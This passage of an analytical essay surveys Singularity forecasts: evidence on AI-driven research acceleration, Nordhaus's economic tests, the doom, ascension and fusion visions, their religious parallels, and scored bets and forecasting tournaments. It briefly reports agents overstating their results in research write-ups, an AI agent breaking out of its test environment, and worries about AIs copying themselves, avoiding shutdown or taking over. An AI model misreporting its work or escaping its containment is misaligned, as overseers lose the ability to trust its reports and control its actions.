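Google DeepMind reviewed its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, the technology site Decrypt reported. AI was already writing most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, but an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

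DeepMind's result is a reason not to measure progress by the amount of code written. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, in an entry in the organisation's *Notes*, estimated from this that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive. That gain is large but far less than eightfold, and the gain in overall progress is smaller still because experiments continue to take time and chips.

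Epoch AI tested AI on a more demanding task, a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Most human projects don't produce a method that good either, and Epoch AI compared the agents with only one paper.

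*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on model capabilities, reports a similar weakness. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff thought useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a quick automatic way to check whether a research direction is good.

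These failures are compatible with a real speed-up. A researcher who still has to choose every experiment can run many more of them if AI writes the code. On this evidence, AI progress probably accelerated at two leading companies, and AI probably helped, though outsiders can't determine by how much. If "the Singularity has begun" means only that, it may well be true, but it doesn't follow that the acceleration will cause further acceleration.

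### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for a singularity in the economy as a whole. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he asked what signs would appear in the statistics if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. The answer depends on how easily computers can replace other things, above all human labour.

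A standard formula makes the point. Let K be the amount of computing capital, L the amount of labour and Y total output:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ = ½, they are good substitutes. If ρ = −1, each is of little use without the other, like a lorry and its driver. In the table, labour stays at 1 while the number of computers increases.

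| Computing capital | Output, good substitutes | Computers' share of income | Output, poor substitutes | Computers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 91% | 1.98 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 99% | 2.00 | 0.01% |

If computers are poor substitutes for labour, no quantity of them can double output, because labour limits production. Good substitutes would let output keep rising, and people could spend part of it on more computers. An approaching singularity should therefore show up in ordinary data long before it arrives. Capital's share of national income should rise, information technology should make up a growing share of that capital, and productivity growth should accelerate. Consumers would also have to spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these got cheaper.

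Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. In particular, productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that, on his extrapolations, a singularity would be about a century away. His data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether language models substitute for labour better than earlier software did. The tests are still good, and anyone can repeat them with newer data.

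The newer figures show a boom, but not yet the productivity growth that Nordhaus's tests require. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in his November 2026 essay "The AI Boom's Two Engines" that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The construction is on course to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, roughly what the US economy normally gains in four months. This growth comes from spending, so the data centres would have added much the same to GDP during construction even if the AI inside them turned out to be useless. Furman calls the signs of growth from productivity "debatable and not large".

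This is strong evidence against any claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but only weak evidence against the claim that acceleration has begun inside a few laboratories, because economic statistics can lag far behind technology. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of their productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

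### Critics who reject the idea of a Singularity

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this kind of delay will matter more than anything happening in the laboratories. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", from November 2026, they take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change.

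They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That fits the autumn of 2026 better than most accounts, since models were settling famous mathematical problems while failing to design a useful evaluation. It would fit much less well if models stopped failing at open-ended tasks over the next year or two. The argument about organisations also has a gap, because an AI company can rebuild its work around AI far faster than a hospital or a ministry can, and the intelligence explosion is supposed to start in AI companies. For everyone else, the three recommend reforming institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

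In "AI as Social Technology", Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, compare large models with markets and bureaucracies and reject the idea that AI is a developing mind. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and an official form reduces a life to a few categories. Both lose a great deal of detail but let huge numbers of strangers coordinate. On this view, a language model similarly condenses everything people have written. The useful questions are then who gains power from these summaries and whom they misrepresent, as with markets and bureaucracies.

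Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post that the Singularity had already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that it brought runaway technological growth that nobody could predict, along with vast inhuman systems for processing information. By his account it was over by 1918, about a century before Altman and Musk place it.

The comparison is a good corrective to the habit of treating every large change as unprecedented, but a weaker account of what AI can do. A summary of existing mathematics does not contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that a bureaucracy also achieves things that none of its officials could, and that people built and guided the system that found the proof. But people make the decisions in markets and bureaucracies. Good's argument concerns machines that could design their successors without people, and calling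 such machines social technology doesn't show that nobody can build them.

Nate Silver, the election forecaster, objects instead to the word "gentle". In "The singularity won't be gentle", he argues that if AI has even a fraction of the effect on work and daily life that Silicon Valley expects, the political consequences will be profound and unpredictable. Altman's post gives him some support, since it lists the loss of whole classes of jobs among the "very hard parts". Altman expects that a much richer world will be able to afford new policies in response. But even if change looks smooth over several decades, a great many people can lose their jobs in a single year. They may not be the ones who get richer, and they can vote before the new policies arrive.

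## What the visions assume and what they share

AI ends human-led history in all three of the doom, ascension and fusion visions. The visions differ on how that happens, whether anyone could prevent it and what would be left of people afterwards.

| | Doom vision (Yudkowsky) | Ascension vision (Kurzweil) | Fusion vision (Mir) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives change | AI that improves AI | Each generation of information technology helps to build the next | People push every medium to its limit, where it reverses |
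| Can people stop it? | Yes, by not building superintelligence | No, or only at far too high a price | No |
| Does AI have goals of its own? | Yes, and nobody knows how to choose them | Not as a rival, because it extends people | Only if it awakens by itself |
| What happens to people | They all die | They merge with AI and gain enormously | They fuse with AI or, more probably, AI replaces them |
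| Date | None | Human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity by 2045 | None of his own |
| What people should do | Ban it worldwide | Build it with care, and live long enough to benefit | Accept it and try to understand it |

Of the three forecasts, only Yudkowsky's is conditional. He predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so a century without superintelligence would not prove him wrong. It would prove Kurzweil wrong, and Mir would find it hard to explain.

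### Whether people can choose the machines' goals

According to the blogger Smith, Kurzweil sees AI as an extension of people, not a competitor. If that is right, there is little reason to ask what AI wants apart from what people want. But Kurzweil also expects machines to match people some years before anyone connects a brain to them, and Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion could happen in much less time than that.

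The gap between the arrival of AI and the merger of humans with it is probably longer than Kurzweil expects. AI has arrived roughly on his schedule, but brain implants are decades behind it. The ascension vision therefore depends on solving alignment before the merger starts, by some means other than the merger.

By 2024 Kurzweil had accepted much of this. *The Singularity is Nearer* discusses methods of alignment, such as having two AIs debate so that each exposes the flaws in the other's argument. He and Yudkowsky now disagree mainly about how hard the problem is, and experiments on existing models can provide at least some evidence about that.

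Yudkowsky's and Kurzweil's full forecasts can't both be true. If developers reach superintelligence with something like present methods, people can't be both dead, as Yudkowsky predicts, and merged with it in 2045, as Kurzweil predicts. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out a merger. He and Soares suggest that during a ban on superintelligence, researchers could try to make people more intelligent, so that someone might eventually solve alignment. If enhanced people then built a safe superintelligence by other methods and merged with it, this wouldn't contradict Yudkowsky's prediction about present methods, and Kurzweil would be wrong only about the dates.

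### Whether the merged being is still human

Suppose that in 2060 a woman's biological brain does a millionth of her thinking and a computer does the rest. She would still be human by Kurzweil's definition, while Mir would say that a nonhuman age had begun. The two writers could agree on every fact about how she works and what she remembers, so if humans merge with AI, both forecasts could be true of the same event.

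The disagreement is partly about terminology, and scholars can accept Kurzweil's description and still side with Mir. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, calls the product of Kurzweil's merger a "metahuman" and says it would end human evolution.

There is also the factual question of whether the merged being would still care about what the person cared about before. If the computer does nearly all the thinking and has acquired its own goals in training, the woman's old wishes may have very little influence on what the merged being wants. This is the alignment problem within a single mind, so Kurzweil's optimism about the merger depends on the same assumption as his optimism about AI in general.

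Mir's replacement route contradicts Kurzweil's prediction, unless some people merge with AI and the rest die out. It is much closer to Yudkowsky's forecast, and both could come true in the same event if the AI that killed everyone was self-conscious, as Mir's definition requires.

### Whether anyone can prevent it

Kurzweil calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny". He traces his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe and divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of people with machines, and the spread of intelligence through all matter. On that scale, a decision by a few governments in the 2020s looks very small. He also argues that stopping the technology would take a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. But if a totalitarian state could stop it, the Singularity isn't destiny, and the question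 becomes what people are willing to sacrifice to stop it.

Only Yudkowsky holds that people can prevent the outcome by not building the machine, though he doesn't say they will. His view is compatible with a forecast that superintelligence will come, but not with a claim that it must. A ban that lasted a century would refute both Kurzweil and Mir, but one that collapsed after two years would not settle whether people can prevent superintelligence, since a better ban might have held.

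Some people who build AI believe it is dangerous and keep building it. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that the industry was gambling with everyone's lives, resigned in September. Two colleagues publicly backed him but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks said that competitive pressure keeps the people closest to the technology building it. Vinge makes the same argument about competition. This pressure makes prevention difficult but not impossible, and the purpose of a treaty is to free competitors from it.

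The advice in the last row of the table conflicts more sharply than the forecasts do. About 62 million people die each year. If AI is about to end ageing and a ban delays that by ten years, up to 620 million people could die as a result. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion. Counting only people alive today, the ban would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, because weaker AI could continue medical research and medicine can't prevent every death. But a ban that only postponed the danger would achieve much less. Even so, someone who shares Kurzweil's hopes for medicine has good reason to support a ban if they also think Hubinger's estimate is about right.

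Mir's advice to accept the process does little harm if nobody can stop it, but if Yudkowsky is right, following that advice means giving up the only chance people have.

### The likeness to religious apocalypse

All three visions end with a break after which history, as people have known it, is over. That idea is far older than computers, and critics call the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks", a nickname Grba (2025) repeats with some sympathy in *Insidious Imaginaries*.

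The most detailed comparison comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: a sense of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that God would give people purified bodies to live there. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI, mainly those by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was writing about copying minds into machines as early as 1978.

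Geraci (2010) restates the evidence in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, comparing ancient Jewish and Christian texts with Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. The ancient texts include Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which date from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. Their writers expected God to defeat evil soon and set up a perfect kingdom, and Paul told the Corinthians that they would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye". In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the problem is the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. The new world is cyberspace, where minds live on as software and can bring back the dead by simulating them. Evolution takes the place of God's plan, and both men see it as leading inevitably to this result.

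Kurzweil is open about the likeness to religion. When an interviewer asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet", and he has called his work a "spiritual quest".

The parallels are close, but Geraci's further claim that apocalyptic religion produced these beliefs is harder to show. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto holds that spiritual power can be present in manufactured things as well as in trees and rivers. Priests performed rituals when the first industrial robots arrived in Japanese factories, and Japanese writers on robots have shown less interest in escaping the body. The contrast is suggestive, but the two cultures differ in many other ways. Jews and Christians are also not alone in wishing to live for ever, since China's First Emperor sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality two centuries before Jesus was born.

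Geraci's three elements fit Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky, whose forecast contains no new world and no new bodies. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, uses a longer pattern that has room for both:

1. The present world is corrupt. For AI believers, the flaws are weak bodies and limited minds.
2. A prophet foretells a great change, which in this case is superintelligence.
3. A time of suffering follows, as people lose their jobs and society breaks down.
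4. Humanity faces destruction by a misaligned AI.
5. A saviour intervenes, in the form of the researcher who solves alignment.
6. Paradise arrives, with abundance and digital immortality.

Thelot adds that superintelligence plays the Antichrist, because it deceives people by pretending to be good. But the match with the religious pattern depends on combining the views of people who disagree. The flawed body and digital immortality come from Kurzweil, and the threat of destruction comes from Yudkowsky. Thelot says that in the religious pattern the catastrophe is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky wants a ban because he thinks the catastrophe is neither inevitable nor necessary.

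Thelot also asks who would be saved. The best-known visionaries are mostly rich Western men, and the futures they describe, such as uploading one's mind or leaving the planet, would suit people who could afford them. AI systems already treat people unequally, for example when facial recognition misidentifies Black faces. This is a fair challenge to Kurzweil, who describes the effects of the merger in much more detail than who would pay for it.

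The fusion vision has religious roots too. The Mercatus Center's review of Mir's book describes the united humanity that Jaspers foresaw as a secular version of the Kingdom of God. According to Plough's *Will There Be an AI Apocalypse?* (2024), McLuhan called himself neither an optimist nor a pessimist but "an apocalyptic", and said that apocalypse meant salvation. He thought the old world had already ended, and that people could regain some control by learning to see how their media affected them. Mir keeps the idea of an ending but has little of McLuhan's hope.

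*The Singularity Has Already Happened*, an essay in the religious magazine First Things, accepts the likeness and gives a theological answer to it. It follows the French thinker René Girard, who argued that people copy one another's desires, fight over the same things, and restore peace by killing a scapegoat whom everyone believes guilty. In the essay's account, Christianity revealed that the victim was innocent. This made it harder to explain disasters by blaming someone, which left room for science. Christianity also replaced an endless cycle of violence with a history that leads somewhere new. The essay argues that Kurzweil has inherited a Christian idea of time and left out God. It holds that "transcendence cannot be engineered" and that the only true singularity was the Incarnation, when God became man in Jesus.

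Girard's history is doubtful. He held that people invented science because they had stopped burning witches, but Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619, while his mother stood accused of witchcraft. The essay's conclusion doesn't really depend on this history, though. It is about what could save people, and a Christian can accept all of it and still believe that a superintelligence might kill them. According to the essay, people may need to prepare for a world after superintelligence.

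### Whether the likeness counts against the forecasts

Because of this resemblance to religion, Thelot gives the warnings less weight as a guide to policy and values them mainly for the ancient fears they reveal. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) went further, arguing that anyone who asks whether Kurzweil's idea is true has misunderstood what prophecy is. The obvious reply is that resemblance to religion does not show whether a belief is true. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

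H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* correctly predicted part of the next hundred years, although the Kenyon Review wrote that not even Wells could have predicted their course in 1914. In the novel, scientists learn to release the energy of the atom, "atomic bombs" destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors found a world government and live in plenty. This plot fits Thelot's six stages very well. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, a year before he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, but no world government followed. A policymaker in 1939 would have been terribly wrong to dismiss the bomb because the story sounded like Revelation, and also wrong to expect paradise afterwards.

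The reply still goes too far if it means that the likeness is no evidence at all. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected an apocalypse. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, written around 2018, notes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asks why anyone should believe the latest ones. This is a better argument against ascension than against doom. People could have recorded the arrival of a promised paradise, but nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so people could only ever observe failed predictions of extinction.

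Most of those 200 forecasts also came from scripture or visions, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec pointed to trends that anyone could measure. Geraci concedes that this is more promising, but he doubted that such trends led anywhere near godlike machines, citing Kurzweil's work at Google on software that suggested short replies to emails. Eight years later, systems that also learned by predicting text have settled famous mathematical problems. Uploading a mind looks about as remote as it did then. The predictions of godlike machines and of mind uploading resembled religious ones equally, so the resemblance could not have helped anyone in 2018 judge which would see progress.

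The likeness does make the number of believers weaker evidence, since a story can appeal to people whether or not it is true. Wishful thinking might also affect the predicted dates. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, suggested that forecasters tend to place the Singularity just within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in 2012 against 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern, but more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. A date in that range is soon enough to be exciting but late enough that the forecaster won't be proved wrong for years, so the dates deserve some suspicion even though fear of death doesn't seem to explain them.

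### A disagreement about technological change

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, offer a different account of what people in these debates share. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they set aside whether AI will help or harm people and ask why some experts expect it to transform society at all. They call these experts "transformationalists" and the rest "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, are willing to forecast the distant future but use different curves. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

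Kurzweil and Mir are clearly strong transformationalists. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the scheme well, because he is very confident about what superintelligence would do but denies that anyone has to build it.

Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree less about the machines than about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle.

One question is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it if it did. Another is how much history forecasters may use and how far ahead they can reasonably look. Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. Long trends appeal to forecasters because they make the future look orderly. The American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production, and in 1909 predicted that progress would be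 heading straight for infinity by 2025. Forecasts that growth will level off can also fail. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but use in the United States has reached about 92%.

The third question is whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. If obstacles arrive faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If ideas arrive faster, each advance makes the next one easier, and the result is a Singularity. This is close to Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, but applied to the whole economy instead of a single AI. Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means the world must double its research effort over the same period to keep progress steady.

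Fisher and Severini are right that expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on history. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who explained his own worry about extinction partly by saying he was "mildly depressed". They also doubt the expert surveys behind the expectation of human-level AI by mid-century held by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The more recent survey had a response rate of only 31%, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters organised.

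But evidence bears on these disputes more than they suggest. Whether a merged being is human may be a philosophical question, but experiments can partly answer whether training can give an AI the intended goals, as well as their own third question. Acemoglu expected AI to do much better where success is easy to measure than where it isn't. That fits well with AI's record in 2026, which includes famous proofs but poor research designs. Fisher and Severini also reported the worry that models would get worse as they learned from text written by other models. So far that has not stopped progress, which has probably sped up at some companies.

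Their best point is that believing human-level AI is inevitable can help bring it about. If enough powerful companies and governments believe it is coming whatever they do, each will race to build it first. An outcome that depends on what people believe does not follow from a law of the universe, as Kurzweil supposes, or from a law of media, as Mir does. Warnings can also speed up the race, because a developer who fears superintelligence may decide that it would be safer to build it before someone more careless does. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

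## Bets, forecasting tournaments and graded forecasts

Kurzweil attached dates to his predictions, so others could score them, and his bet with Kapor ends in 2029. The prediction of doom has no date, and nobody could collect on a winning bet that everyone will die. People who want to test it have looked for earlier events on which believers and sceptics make different predictions, or have written it as a dated scenario.

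### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and they chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold within the usual time limits by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

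The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. The winner would gain the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of his probability for the actual outcome to the loser's. A gold medal would give Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. No medal would give Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first recommended that update, then backed off in a footnote, saying it would be reasonable not to update much because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

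Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same standard. Some of Christiano's readers had worried that a program built for a few types of problem might narrowly win gold in an easy year, but OpenAI's model was not specialised. Both companies' models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, the hardest. Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and he was right about that, though Yudkowsky had not bet against him on it.

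Christiano had written in advance that losing would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. It gave no evidence about what goals an AI would have, and most of the argument for doom depends on those goals.

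The two men also failed to agree on a bet closer to their real dispute. Christiano offered a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled, in Christiano's words, "before the end of days".

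Christiano has since become much more alarmed about the near future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. A takeover that soon would come before the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano had expected first, and would settle that part of the argument in Yudkowsky's favour.

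### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A single bet between two people is weak evidence about whose judgement to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a much larger contest, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts on a particular threat, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, mainly in world politics. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

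The arguments persuaded hardly anyone. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Four of the AI questions concerned tests: school competition problems (MATH), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long passages (QuALITY) and the Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

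| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Under Christiano's scoring method, the experts would gain about six bits from these four questions, making them more than 60 times as credible as the superforecasters. That figure is far too high because the four results are not independent. They all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Judged on any single row, the experts are two to four times as credible.

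Experts lost their advantage on green technology. Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were usually more optimistic. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect more from the technologies they study, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

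Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

The institute also checked whether people who worried about AI were better forecasters. It sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. It found no significant correlation, so this record supports neither the worried nor the unworried. The test was not strong, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and many were about unlikely events that did not happen, for which forecasters could score well just by giving low probabilities.

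More recent forecasts of AI itself show the same order as the table. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader predicted something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good guess. He was not neutral, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

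These results are a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' predictions of slow AI progress. They are a much weaker reason to reject superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, since someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and right that it won't kill everyone. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

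### The search for cruxes

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, reports on an attempt to find out why people worried about AI and sceptics disagreed so much. In April and May 2023, the institute had 11 people from each side spend eight weeks reading, arguing and explaining each other's views. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

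At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants attributed their changes in forecast to something other than the arguments, although each side could summarise the other's case well. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is wider than that between typical experts and typical superforecasters.

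The participants' main task was to find cruxes, observable events, usually by 2030, that would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. To see how a crux is measured, suppose the question is whether testers will find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

- A worried forecaster now puts catastrophe at 20% and thinks such a finding is 50% likely. It would raise the estimate to 25%, and its absence would lower it to 15%.
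- A sceptic now puts catastrophe at 0.1% and thinks the finding is 10% likely. It would raise the estimate to 1%, and its absence would lower it to about zero.

The gap is now 19.9 percentage points, and would grow to 24 points with the finding or shrink to 15 without it. If the true chance of the finding is 30%, halfway between the two estimates, the expected gap is 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 15 = 17.7 points. Resolving the crux would therefore narrow the gap by about 11% on average.

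This works only because the two people disagree about how likely the finding is. If they agreed, the expected gap would not change, because each person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they might have later. A good crux must therefore matter to both sides, and they must disagree about how it is likely to turn out.

The participants didn't find a question that would resolve much of their disagreement. For the median pair, one of the best questions would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them, and worried participants said several more years without one would reassure them. The OpenAI agent that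 broke out of its test environment in July 2026 showed one dangerous ability, but not the ability to avoid shutdown.

Otherwise the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that seek power. Two frequently debated topics, progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, were not strong cruxes for either side. This limits what anyone can infer about doom from the Olympiad result or the famous proofs of 2026.

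The institute thinks part of the problem is unavoidable. If one event before 2030 could settle most of the disagreement, people would already have accounted for its likelihood and would disagree less. Cruxes are also hard to judge because they are conditional, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if something else happened first. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

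The two sides' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being.

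The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens, which is close to asking for the date of the Singularity. The worried group's median answer was 2045, the same year Kurzweil predicts, and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic in this study therefore also expected human-led history to end, but not for another four centuries.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One reader of the results argued that if a long argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This is a fair point about arguments with many steps, but those records came mostly from questions about politics, and superforecasters did badly on AI, as the table above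 shows.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI long predate these tournaments. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 predictions about AI, dating from 1950 onwards, that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

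Forecasters seem to have long favored dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI had clustered at about the same distance. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions after the removal of duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries. Forecasters in it also expected similar waits before and after 2000, apart from six very early ones who were unusually optimistic.

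Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as recording whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by profession. The table adds the median dates from AI Impacts.

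| Forecasters | Expect AI in 10–25 years | Expect it in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

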